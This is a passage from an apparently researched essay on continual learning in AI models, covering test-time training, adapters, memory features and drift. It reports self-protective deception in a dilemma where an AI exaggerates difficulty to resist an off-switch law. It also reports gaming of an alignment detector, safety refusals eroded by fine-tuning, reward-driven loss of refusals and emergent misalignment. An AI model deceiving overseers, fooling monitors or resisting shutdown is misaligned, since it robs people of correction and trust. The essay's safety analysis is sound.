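For example, suppose a memory is a single number that starts at 0 and should return 1 when the key is 1, with $\theta = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0$. The first time the pair appears, the gradient is −2 and the memory moves to 0.2. The second time, the gradient is −1.6, but half of the first change carries over, so the memory moves by 0.26, to 0.46. The third time, it moves to about 0.70. The surprise shrinks as the memory approaches the right answer.

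Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni tested models with 170 million to 760 million weights, which is small by commercial standards, and reported that the design could handle contexts of more than two million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025), a later reimplementation, describes the original results as difficult to reproduce because they came without code and several design choices were under-specified.

### Hope: blocks that change at different speeds

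Titans combines a fast-changing memory with weights that stay fixed. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, add speeds in between. Their design, called Hope, replaces the usual MLP block with a chain of blocks that each follow their own schedule. Block $\ell$ changes only once every $C^{(\ell)}$ tokens:

$$\theta^{(\ell)}_{i+1} = \theta^{(\ell)}_i - \begin{cases} \displaystyle\sum_{t=i-C^{(\ell)}}^{i} \eta^{(\ell)}_t\, f(\theta^{(\ell)}_t; x_t) & \text{if } i \text{ is a multiple of } C^{(\ell)} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

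Here $\theta^{(\ell)}$ is the block's weights, $\eta^{(\ell)}_t$ is its step size and $f$ is the error signal, such as a gradient. Over 8,192 tokens, three blocks with intervals of 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens would change 16 times, 4 times and once, respectively. An ordinary transformer is the special case of a single block that never changes.

The slower blocks are meant to reduce forgetting. When new text overwrites something in a fast block, a slow block may still hold it. To test this, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues had models learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang from material in the context. A standard model did much worse when it learned one language after the other than when it learned each separately. Hope with three additional levels of memory recovered almost all of the loss.

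They trained models with 760 million and 1.3 billion weights from scratch. They also converted existing Llama models with about 3 billion and 8 billion weights, which took further training on 15 billion tokens. Transformers still did better on short tests of exact recall.

Hope's inventors want to end the division between training and use, but they still classify test-time training as a form of in-context learning, because what the model has learned disappears when the context does. *ATLAS* (2025) calls it "test time memorization" instead, because typically no skill carries over once the software clears the memory.

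### TTT-E2E: training on the next token

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, dispense with keys and values. Their method, TTT-E2E, keeps training the model to predict the next token, as in pretraining, on whatever text it is reading:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{old}} - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{batch}} \nabla \ell_t(W_{\text{old}})$$

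$W_{\text{old}}$ and $W_{\text{new}}$ are the changeable weights before and after one batch of text, $\eta$ is the step size, $b$ is the number of tokens in a batch (about 1,000 in the main experiments) and $\ell_t$ is the error in predicting token $t$. Attention over about the last 8,000 tokens covers the text that the weights have not yet been updated on.

The "end-to-end" part happens before release. For each training text, the software carries out these updates, measures the prediction errors along the way, and then adjusts the starting weights $W_0$ to reduce those errors. This prepares the model to work well while its weights change. In a small experiment, switching on updates in a model trained to stay fixed helped much less.

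Only MLP layers in the last quarter of the network change. Each block in that quarter also has a second MLP layer that stays fixed, as "safe" storage for knowledge from pretraining. Whenever the model's own output fills a batch, the software also updates the weights on that output before the model continues.

Tandon and colleagues tested models with 125 million to 3 billion weights. At 128,000 tokens, the largest version processed its input 2.7 times faster than a transformer with full attention and predicted text slightly better. But it was bad at finding exact details, because compression discards details that seem irrelevant. It retrieved a long random identifier from a text of that length 3% of the time, against 64% for full attention. Training was also 3.4 times slower than usual at the short text lengths used for most pretraining.

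### Larger tests in 2026

By 2026 researchers could add test-time training to existing models. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that updates the final matrix inside a model's existing MLP blocks, usually after every 512 or 1,024 tokens. The researchers tested it on models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. The 14-billion model's accuracy on long-text tasks of 64,000 tokens rose from 67.9% to 70.6%. When the model also used a separate technique for extending its context window, the gain was smaller, from 81.3% to 82.5%.

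These gains are modest, but Feng and colleagues found that running the method added negligible time and memory. Preparing the 4-billion-parameter model did take further training on about 35 billion tokens. At the end of each document, the software resets the changed weights to their original values.

Other researchers use much larger updates to solve a single hard problem. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), a model attempts a problem many times, learning from its scores through reinforcement learning as it goes. The method set new records on almost every problem the researchers tried. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) applied weight updates of this kind to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with about 120 billion weights. It also tested a cheaper method, in which only an 8-billion-weight model learns and its output guides the frozen large model's attempts. On a puzzle about polyominoes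 (shapes made of joined squares), the cheaper method cost about 58% less and scored 83.19, against 83.72 for updating the large model directly.

A model's size therefore no longer rules out test-time training. However, the 120-billion-weight experiment had a program to score each attempt, and a chatbot giving personal advice has no such program.

### Small sets of weights for one user

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the technique behind Google's customised Gemini models, gives each customer a small add-on called an adapter. Suppose one of the model's weight matrices, $W$, has $d$ rows and $d$ columns. LoRA leaves $W$ alone and trains two thin matrices whose product has the same shape:

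$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. If $d$ is 4,096 and $r$ is 8, then $W$ contains about 16.8 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. They contain so few because the change is limited to $r$ independent directions, which is often enough to teach a style or a narrow skill.

A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes. An adapter with 20 million weights takes up 40 megabytes. Storing a separate copy of the model for each of a million users would take 16,000 terabytes, while storing a separate adapter for each would take 40 terabytes.

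Some researchers therefore see adapters as a form of personal memory. AI Briefs' *A 4B Web Agent Catches Up to Closed CUAs* (2026) summarises a paper on the possibility of "millions of personal models" attached to one shared model with a trillion weights. Gwern, in *Guardian Angels*, proposes personal models that keep training on their user's data so that they learn to imitate the user's values and preferences. Keeping personal data out of the shared weights also makes it easier to remove. ScienceToStartup, a site that rates research for its commercial potential, describes a design in which this takes only a simple deletion.

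An adapter's small size also limits what it can hold. Experiments on test-time training illustrate this limit, although they use different methods. When Tandon and colleagues updated only one or three layers of a 24-layer model, the model made poor use of longer texts. Updating six layers solved the problem. A small adapter may learn how a company formats its reports without absorbing everything its staff know.

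### How long an update lasts and who receives it

| Update | Who receives it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Tab and Composer retraining | Everyone who uses the model | Into later checkpoints, unless the company reverses it |
| Titans, TTT-E2E and in-place updates | One session or document | Until the software resets the weights |
| A customer's adapter | One person or organisation | Until someone retrains or deletes it |

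Tandon and colleagues draw a similar contrast between shared and individual learning. A chatbot that its developer updates every hour from the internet is still the same for everyone at any given moment, whereas a person learns from their own life and nobody else receives the result.

The accidental safeguard depends more on the reset than on the update. A model that returns to its tested weights after each document can't accumulate changes from one user to the next. But the reset is only a step in the software, and a company may have good commercial reasons to save the changed weights instead. Tandon and colleagues cite work on a robot that learned from a video stream of its workstation and improved much more without the reset. If the same held for office work, customers would probably ask for assistants that never reset.

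### What still makes updates expensive

Providers save money when users share weights, because a chip must read the weights from memory to produce each token, and one reading can serve a whole batch of users. Suppose 64 people are using the 16-gigabyte model above. If they share weights, the chip reads 16 gigabytes to produce one token for each of them, or 0.25 gigabytes per person. If each person had a separate model, it would read 16 gigabytes per person, 64 times as much. If they shared the model but each had a 40-megabyte adapter, it would read about 18.6 gigabytes in total, or 0.29 per person. Small adapters are therefore the most plausible route to private weights, although these figures leave out the memory each conversation needs.

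This saving is smaller for designs that change more of the model. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that Titans changes only its memory network, while Hope can change almost all of its weights in each session. Titans must also store a momentum term as large as the memory itself.

Learning also takes computation. An ordinary model only runs from input to output, while a learning model must also work out how much each changeable weight contributed to the error. This adds little computation for in-place updates. Reinforcement learning on a single problem takes far more, because the model has to make and score many attempts, so it is probably worthwhile only for valuable problems.

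Noisy feedback also makes private learning harder. Jackson and colleagues need large batches of data to make progress with Composer even when every example comes from the current model. If a user accepts 25% of suggestions in the long run, the rate in a sample of 100 would typically be off by about 4 percentage points, enough to hide a small improvement. Tab handles about 33 million requests in two hours. If only one in a hundred led to a visible suggestion, the typical error would still be under a tenth of a percentage point. A company can therefore learn from all its users in hours, while one person's reactions might take months to show the same effect. Explicit corrections carry more information than clicks, so private learning will probably rely on them or on the user's own documents.

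Forgetting remains a problem for updates that persist. Chen and colleagues compare the main remedies. Developers can mix in old training data, but they have to store that data, which sometimes includes private data. They can limit how much the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks can change, which needs little storage. They can also put new knowledge in separate modules such as adapters, which protects the original weights well but adds a little delay and makes it harder for learning one task to help with another. These methods mostly aim to preserve skills and knowledge, and a model that still writes good code may have lost some of its safety training.

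### Products that learn in their weights

As of December 2026, Cursor's Tab and Composer are the clearest documented cases of commercial language models whose weights routinely change because of use. An account published in March 2026 described the five-hour cycle and gave test results for Composer 1.5. Cursor has since released Composer 2.5, and it is unclear whether it still uses the same cycle. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain described their approach as unusual, since most other providers released a new model only every few months.

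The best-known assistants personalise their answers mainly with stored notes, as in the ChatGPT and Claude Code features that Hornstein describes in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*. Early in 2026, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* stated that no frontier model could learn by updating its weights during use. Companies don't have to announce when a model gains this ability, so the lack of announcements since then is weak evidence that none has.

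Several start-ups want to go further. Engram's founders, interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, plan to train a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that the model knows the company as well as an employee of several years would. Experiential Labs already advertises something similar through the start-up investor Y Combinator. It uses a customer's AI traffic to build a simulation of that customer's tasks, trains a smaller model in the simulation, and gives that model more of the work as it improves. The customer owns the weights. These are the companies' own descriptions, and they don't establish how often any customer's model changes.

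A company that wanted to copy Cursor's cycle could rent much of the infrastructure. Moonshot, which makes the open model underlying Composer 2, says Cursor uses that model through Fireworks, a company that hosts both reinforcement learning and model serving (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cursor's large and constant supply of user reactions would be harder to get, so companies with popular products have the easiest route to rapid retraining.

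## Memory that persists while the weights stay fixed

A memory feature changes what a frozen model reads before it answers. In symbols, a reply is

$$y = f_\theta\big(x,\, R(s, x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the user's message, $s$ is everything in the store, $R$ is the software that picks part of the store to show the model, and $f_\theta$ is the frozen model. Each new note changes $s$, so the same model can later answer the same question differently.

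### From one conversation to the next

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps that commercial memory services share. Extraction turns a conversation into snippets of text, retrieval finds those that may matter in a new conversation, and formatting inserts them into the context.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot in March that they suspect coffee gives them headaches and are giving it up for a month. In a service such as Mem0, a language model extracts notes from chats, and it might write "Avoids coffee, which causes headaches." In June the user asks for breakfast ideas. The software finds the note and places it above the question. The model receives the note but not the March chat, and the note omits the date, the one-month limit and the user's doubt.

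### Profiles, files, skills and personal agents

ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a short list, which Fortune (2024) reported would hold a couple of thousand tokens. It relied on strong cues such as the word "remember". According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process in April 2025 that goes through past chats and selects what to keep without being asked. A stronger version, released in June 2026, also revises notes as time passes, so a trip planned for July becomes a trip that the user took. The technology publication The Decoder reported that the score on OpenAI's tests of whether answers stay current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, which means about a quarter of those answers are still wrong.

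According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory feature can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail. It has no separate limit on how much chat history it can use. ChatGPT looks for personal context only when this seems likely to improve a reply, and it may also use what it finds to word a web search.

People write standing instructions for Claude Code in files named CLAUDE.md. An organisation, a team and an individual can each have one. The software joins these files and loads them at the start of a session, just after the developer's instructions. A team usually shares its project file, so one edit affects every member's sessions. Anthropic warns that if two rules conflict, the model may follow either one arbitrarily. For anything that must always happen, the company recommends a hook, a command that the software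 runs at a fixed point regardless of the model's output.

A skill is a written procedure that stays out of the context until the user calls for it or the model judges it relevant. Some agents write their own skills, including Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, the two personal agents studied in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Hermes-Agent has a tool for managing skills and a background process that rewrites entries in its memory and the user's profile. OpenClaw keeps its memory as text files in the user's workspace and writes skills once the user turns on a plugin. Such an agent can turn a passing remark into a standing procedure that nobody asked for.

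### How a mistake survives summarising

A memory system has to keep shortening its notes, or they will fill the context window. If it summarises an earlier summary, it can't recover anything the earlier one left out. If a weekly rewrite has a 5% chance of dropping the word "suspects" from the note about coffee, the word has a $0.95^{52}$, or about 7%, chance of lasting a year. The claim will probably survive, because it is short and looks useful.

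Rereading the original conversations would help, because they still contain the doubt. ChatGPT's background process uses chat history, but it is unclear from OpenAI's description whether each revision starts from the chats or from the previous summary.

Old sources can also bring back an error the user has removed. Deleting a chat in ChatGPT does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact completely to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the fact, and to clear it from the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps.

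The 5% figure is only an illustration, but an agent can make a claim sound more certain the first time it writes the claim in a note. In 38.8% of Mao and colleagues' runs, the saved note gave a claim more authority than the user had given it.

### Whether better notes are enough

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay from early 2026, argues that notes and long contexts can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, an agent would write a few short memories that always stay in its context and detailed documentation to look up when needed.

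The essay gives the example of an agent with a context window of one million tokens. If a task needs 500,000 tokens, the other 500,000 are free for memories. An agent that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories about each would fill that space in 50 days. If it wrote only 1,000 tokens a day in total, filling the space would take 500 days. By then the developer would probably have released a better model, which could inherit the memories and compress them. The agent would learn the particulars of a job from its memories and get its general ability from each new release.

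Models have written poor notes because it is hard for a model to work out what it knows that a fresh copy of itself would not, and then to say it briefly. The essay sketches an untested way to train this skill. A model would finish a task and write notes, fresh copies would attempt other tasks with those notes, and the reward would depend on how they all did, with a penalty for long notes. About a tenth of the later tasks would be unrelated, so that the model would learn when to ignore its notes.

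Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks notes can't support open-ended learning, by which he means building up whole new ways of understanding a subject. He distinguishes this kind of knowledge from information, which a database can hold. He argues that no set of notes would give a 15-year-old the abilities of a 35-year-old expert.

Byrnes's main example is a model trained on text with all linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, removed. The model is then given several textbooks on the subject in its context. The concepts build on each other, so understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A human student spends weeks learning this, and their brain changes along the way, but a frozen model has to interpret the books afresh for every token it produces, using a fixed number of layers. Byrnes predicts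 that it would fail at problems that go beyond the books.

The best objection is that a model can reason in writing. It can work out one concept, write an explanation suited to how it reads, and build on it in later tokens, so the chain of reasoning doesn't have to fit into one pass through the layers. Byrnes replies that the explanation is just more textbook material, which the model must again interpret with unchanged weights, but nobody has run the experiment.

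The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of work. An agent that answers a company's phones already has the concepts it needs from pretraining and lacks only the specific details, which notes can supply. A system that spends years developing a new science is much closer to Byrnes's case. Companies may therefore be able to sell much of what customers want from continual learning without changing the weights. The pressure to change them will be strongest in research.

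### What memory removes and what it leaves

Once a system has memory, its mistakes and its conclusions about its own aims persist after the session ends. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives the example of an agent that notices a conflict between being helpful and harmless, and resolves it by ranking one above the other. An agent with memory can save that conclusion and start the next job from it.

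Memory also makes the same model behave differently for different users. In May 2025 the programmer Simon Willison had to restart an experiment with ChatGPT because it had picked up Willison's location from earlier chats. Willison complained that a complex set of extra conditions could now "invisibly affect" the output. Reproducing a fault now requires a copy of the user's memory store as well as the right version of the model.

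Keeping the model fixed is still valuable because test results continue to describe it with an empty memory store. ChatGPT users can get close to that state by starting a temporary chat with personalisation off, then compare its answers with their usual ones. They can also delete a bad note, which affects nobody else unless several agents share the store.

Stored notes can only produce behaviour in a frozen model that the same text would also tend to produce if a tester typed it into the context. Testers could in principle find that behaviour before release, but there are far too many possible sets of notes to try.

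### Experiments with notes and fixed weights

Bensal and colleagues tested three commercial memory services with 598 questions on science, medicine and morals. For each question, language models acted out a conversation in which a user expressed a plausible misconception. The researchers then asked a model the question alone, with the whole conversation in its context, or with only the notes that a memory service had made. They counted how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions that it had answered correctly when asked alone. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

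| What the model could read | Moral questions | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

The full conversation also contained the misconception, so most of the damage came from what the notes left out or how the software presented them. On the moral questions, Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 notes, totalling 47 tokens. These memory services mostly preserve what the user believes, whether or not it is true. With Mem0, the rate was similar whether the assistant in the original chat had supported the user's mistaken view (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user accepted the criticism. When the user had been right from the start, the notes led models to correct between 72% and 87% of the moral questions they had first got wrong.

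The moral results probably overstate the problem. When a model sees only a user's moral view, it might be reasonable to infer that the user wants an answer on those terms. That inference is less plausible for science questions, where the notes caused only about two extra errors per hundred.

Mao and colleagues let the agents decide what to write to their files. They ran 1,600 scripted tasks on Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw with each of 16 models. In each task, a user made a claim during a five-message chat. The researchers then wiped the conversation, kept the agent's files and asked three neutral questions in a new session. In one case, the user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and called the alternative "Sentimental Archiving", which the agent noted as a preference. When the user later asked for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent wrote instructions for the client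 to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

The later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and in 35.6% of runs where it had not. But an agent that readily accepts a claim is probably more likely both to save it and to rely on it even without a saved note, so this gap may exaggerate the effect of saving.

Changing the notes is a better test, and Mao and colleagues did this with one model, MiniMax-M3. A strong instruction against saving brought failures down to the level of runs without notes. Editing the stored notes cut failures from 36.3% to 30.3% in Hermes-Agent and from 37.9% to 31.6% in OpenClaw. The model saved the claim in only about 23% of runs. If a note adds the average 32.5 points in those runs, notes account for about 7.5 points of the overall failure rate, and editing removed about six of those.

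Newer models failed much less often. GPT-5.5 failed in 70.8% of runs in Hermes-Agent and 53.5% in OpenClaw, while GPT-6-Sol failed in 15.2% and 12.7%. But a saved note still more than doubled the newer models' failure rate. The surrounding software also affected failure rates. GLM-5.1 failed in 69.6% of runs in Hermes-Agent but only 20.7% in OpenClaw.

Both studies used real memory software and invented users. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, used a simulation throughout, with 847 workflows in which several agents work together. The paper scores their stability with an index that equals 1 when nothing changes:

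$$\text{ASI} = 0.30\,C + 0.25\,T + 0.25\,I + 0.20\,B$$

Here $C$ is the consistency of responses, $T$ the stability of tool use, $I$ the coordination between agents, and $B$ a group of measures including how often people have to intervene. The index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. Stable systems succeeded at 87.3% of tasks, compared with 50.6% for those that had drifted.

These numbers follow from Rath's assumptions about how agents behave, so they are weak evidence of how often deployed systems drift, though the index may still be useful for monitoring them. In the simulation, workflows with an explicit long-term memory kept 21% more of their stability than those that relied on conversation history. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the other two studies, because a log of past work could keep an agent on its task, while a profile of the user's opinions makes it more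 agreeable.

### How much people can learn by reading the notes

A reader can spot a note such as "ignore the safety policy" at once. Other problems are harder to see.

Length is one obstacle to reviewing an agent's memories. An agent that filled the 500,000 tokens in the prosaic essay's example would have about six novels' worth of memories, not counting its documentation, and few users would read that much. Another model could, but then people would depend on that model's judgement.

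The text that users see may also differ from what the system uses. ChatGPT's memory summary can omit details, and the list of sources under a reply may not show everything that shaped it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a fact but leaves the source in place. Users can ask ChatGPT what it remembers, but models can get this wrong. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, includes questions that test whether a model will confirm memories that are not in its store.

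Claude Code's files are easier to inspect, and a programmer can log which instruction files the software loads and why. But the software strips certain comments from CLAUDE.md before passing it to the model, so a person who opens the file may read lines that the model never received.

Notes that look harmless are the hardest to judge. *PersistBench* (2026), another memory benchmark, identifies cases where a model defers to a user because of claimed expertise in the stored profile. "Works as a nurse" might be true and useful, but it could make the model less likely to correct that user's medical mistakes. Mao and colleagues also found that a saved claim raised failures by about twenty points when the later questions were about a different subject. Someone checking the note about Sentimental Archiving would probably take it for a personal preference and not expect it to appear in advice to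 a client.

To find out what a note does, someone has to run the model with and without it. That takes 20 comparisons for a store of 20 notes. Testing every combination of those notes would take more than a million runs ($2^{20}$), and a large store has thousands of notes.

Notes may also become harder for people to read as models get better at writing them. *Prosaic Continual Learning* acknowledges that its training method could produce very dense memories, because it rewards notes that are short and useful to another copy of the model. A developer could also reward notes that people can understand, but these would probably be longer and leave the agent less space for its work.

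## Drift under ordinary use

A system that keeps learning can change for the worse without an attacker or a software fault. Researchers use "drift" for at least four processes. A model can forget its safety training, learn what its job rewards, generalise a narrow lesson too widely, or revise its values by reflecting on them. A remedy for one process may do nothing for another. An agent with a frozen model can drift in some of these ways through its notes alone, but most of the experiments concern changes to the weights.

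### Forgetting safety training

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to reduce its error on the new data. If the model also uses some of the changed weights to recognise and refuse dangerous requests, it may stop refusing them, because nothing in the new data penalises that change. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats this as catastrophic forgetting, with safety training as the old task and a customer's data as the new one.

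Researchers first gave Llama-2-7B, a small open model, safety training on 10,000 examples. Half were harmful requests paired with refusals, and half were harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 harmless school mathematics problems. Afterwards it gave unsafe answers to 66.0% of the dangerous requests in three standard test sets, a figure called the attack success rate. The rate was 46.4% when the new task was writing Python code instead, and only 6.2% when it was sorting film reviews into positive and negative.

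As a safety-trained model forgets, it seems to move back towards its base model. According to earlier work that *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds on, this happens because pretraining uses far more text than safety training, so further training tends to pull a model back to its pretrained behaviour. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 3,000 general instructions, chosen by how strongly each example would change the weights. Training on the examples with the strongest effect left both models closer to their pretrained versions, and further from their safety-trained ones, than training on examples with a moderate effect.

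The damaging examples had ordinary content, but their answers were mostly short, averaging 11.5 tokens, where the safety-trained model would have written something longer. Training therefore had to change the weights a lot just to change the format. Short answers can't be the whole explanation, because training on sorting film reviews, which also requires very short answers, did the least harm in Alssum and colleagues' tests.

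Safety may also fail suddenly. Bach and colleagues summarise earlier research in which small random changes to the weights of several open models left their refusals intact. Beyond a certain distance from the original weights, refusals collapsed, while general ability declined gradually. Suppose a model starts at a distance of 1 from that threshold and each update moves it 0.01 closer. It would pass safety tests for 99 updates and then fail them badly.

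### Learning what a job rewards

A model can also change because the training signal favours the change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives a hypothetical example in which CodeBot refuses a request, and the user replies that they are a security professional and need the code for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). Some users who say this are telling the truth, and many others who push back are just annoyed developers with work to finish. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies users, it learns that people who push back are usually legitimate, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less.

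Suppose 95 of every 100 people who push back are legitimate and 5 are not. Someone weighing benefits against harms would have CodeBot keep refusing if one harmful case did more than 19 times as much damage as one legitimate case did good ($95/5 = 19$). A reward based on satisfaction leaves out the harm, because all 100 users are pleased when CodeBot gives in. It would therefore favour giving in even if only 5 of the 100 were legitimate. When 95 are legitimate, though, a reviewer who samples these conversations will mostly see CodeBot helping people it should help.

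The mechanism does not depend on refusals. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. Learning this job well means learning to help someone deceive a teacher. The essay adds that jobs lasting weeks may put more pressure on a system to plan towards outcomes, which would make a badly chosen reward more dangerous.

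There is no direct measurement of this drift comparable to Alssum and colleagues' 66.0%, but the two exploits Cursor found in Composer show that a reward from live use can teach behaviour its designers didn't want. This drift also needs a different remedy from forgetting. A company can include examples of a model's old refusals in every update, but if the reward still favours giving in, the two training signals will conflict each time.

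### A narrow lesson that spreads

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly on many unrelated ones. In the best-known example, from 2025, researchers fine-tuned a model to write code with security flaws, and it began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from weakened refusals. A model with weakened refusals does harm when asked, whereas an emergently misaligned model may give a harmful answer to an innocent question.

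Very small changes to a model can have this effect. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment in several model families and sizes, even with rank-1 adapters. For the weight matrix in the earlier LoRA example, such an adapter would contain 8,192 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. An adapter too small to hold everything a company's staff know can still change how a model behaves in general.

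Nobody has established why training on sabotaged code affects answers on other subjects. One possible explanation is based on Anthropic's *persona selection model*, in which a language model writes the lines of a character, the Assistant, and post-training adjusts how that character responds. If this is right, training on sabotaged code may turn the Assistant into the kind of character who would sabotage code, and the same character then answers questions about health or money.

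The effect is also uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity as it read a test question, before any narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answer would be after fine-tuning. Before an update, a developer might be able to use this to decide where to look for problems. The researchers also tried different training schedules, but found no strong examples of one that taught the narrow task equally well and kept the model better behaved elsewhere.

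Estimates of how common the problem is deserve some caution. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites earlier findings that scores for the same answers change substantially with the judge or threshold used, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper's benchmark therefore pairs each harmful training set with a similar harmless one and reports ability, coherence and refusals separately.

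Continual learning makes this process harder to prevent because the developer no longer chooses the training tasks. Before an ordinary release, a company can remove tasks that it knows cause emergent misalignment. But a system that learns on the job learns from the tasks its users give it, and researchers keep finding unexpected triggers.

### Revising values by reflecting on them

An agent might also change its aims by thinking about them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls the main mechanism value systematization, AI researcher Richard Ngo's term for when an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Ngo's example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, who sees them all as following from the aim of maximising welfare. Reasoning like this has led people to care about animal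 suffering. In an extreme form, it can also lead to the conclusion that killing everyone would be good because it would end all suffering.

The essay lists several things that could start an agent reflecting:

- Its goals may conflict, as when helping a user would cause harm.
- It may meet a situation in which people have no settled preferences for it to follow.
- Its developers may ask it to reflect. Anthropic's constitution for Claude expresses the hope that Claude will examine its core values and find that it endorses them.
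- It may change its mind about what exists. An agent that values the welfare of conscious beings could become convinced that consciousness is an illusion. It might go on caring as before, find something else to value, or conclude that nothing matters.

The philosopher Derek Parfit provides a human example of the last kind. He came to believe that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity. He argued that if this is true, no sharp boundary separates our future selves from other people, and it is incoherent to care greatly about our own future welfare but not at all about theirs.

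According to the essay, even an agent built purely for ability would have the habit of questioning goals, because planning involves asking whether an intermediate goal is worth pursuing. This is a reply to the possible objection that an agent needs to think only about how to reach its goal, not about whether the goal is worth reaching. The essay acknowledges that the habit may not extend to the agent's highest aims. Its case is the most speculative of the four because it rests on analogy with people and reasoning about what would be useful to an agent, without experimental evidence.

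Reflection also differs from the other processes in that developers want some of it, because an agent that can't refine its aims may handle new situations badly. If the agent reasons and stores its conclusions in plain language, a person or another model might notice a worrying one before the agent acts on it.

### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

Companies will test each new version and correct or reject the bad ones. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) ask whether that would be enough. Their Alignment Drift Hypothesis is that an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications when developers use fixed and unreliable measures of alignment, even if they select for alignment at every step. An update gate that runs the same imperfect tests every five hours relies on such measures.

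The argument is that random changes to a model's weights should tend to undo its alignment, because aligned settings are unusual among all the possible ones. A warm pot in a cold room is also in an unusual state, and random motion gradually spreads its heat. Developers can remove the versions that look misaligned, but misaligned versions that pass the tests stay, so over time the remaining problems are increasingly ones that the tests can't detect.

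Suppose one update in a hundred introduces a serious fault and the tests catch 95% of these faults. With four updates a year, an average of 0.002 faults a year would get through, or one every 500 years. With 1,750 updates a year, the average would be about 0.9 a year. This assumes that small, frequent updates are as risky as large, rare ones, which may well be false.

Clymer and colleagues raise a problem with their own analogy. A model that is misaligned and also hides it well is in an unusual state too, so it isn't obvious why random change should lead there. The hypothesis needs three further claims, which together form what they call the counting argument:

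1. Many more settings of the weights produce hidden misalignment than produce alignment.
2. A model can move from one kind of setting to the other without getting noticeably worse at its training task along the way.
3. After enough training, a model tends to end up in the larger region, wherever it started.

They knew of no experiment that had tested these claims.

They also built two toy models. One simulates a population of 10,000 agents. In each round, some aligned agents become misaligned, the developers remove those they can detect, and new aligned agents replace them, with traits copied from the survivors. Agents that drift quickly are usually caught early, so slow drifters come to make up the population, and alignment falls only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If real updates followed this rule, 1,750 of them would do about 5.4 times as much damage as four ($\ln 1750 /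 \ln 4$), whereas with a consistent push they would do about 440 times as much. But the total damage depended heavily on how many slow drifters the population started with.

The other toy model shows how training against a detector can wear it out. Leaving aside random noise, the detector's reading is

$$\text{reading} = \min(1,\ a + b)$$

where $a$ is how aligned the model really is and $b$ is how much it has learned to make the detector exaggerate. Training rewards a high reading. Since $a$ and $b$ count equally towards it, training raises them equally. Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and some unlucky data lowers $a$ to 0.9. The reading falls to 0.9, and training corrects it by raising each number by 0.05. The detector reads 1 again, but the model is now only 0.95 aligned. After ten such rounds, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5 and the detector still reads 1.

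Alignment fell to zero in the simulation when models could fool the detector without losing other useful abilities. If fooling the detector damages those abilities, training will work against it. When Clymer and colleagues added this tradeoff to the simulation, alignment no longer fell to zero. A good detector is therefore one that a model cannot fool without getting worse at its work.

### An inconclusive experiment and an objection

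Clymer and colleagues also ran a small experiment to test the simpler half of their hypothesis, that models drift when nobody selects for alignment. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on Alpaca-GPT4, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, and then gave it emails that posed dilemmas. In one, Google DeepMind's policy team asks an AI for technical arguments against a law requiring off switches. The AI can give an accurate assessment or exaggerate the technical difficulty to protect its freedom to operate.

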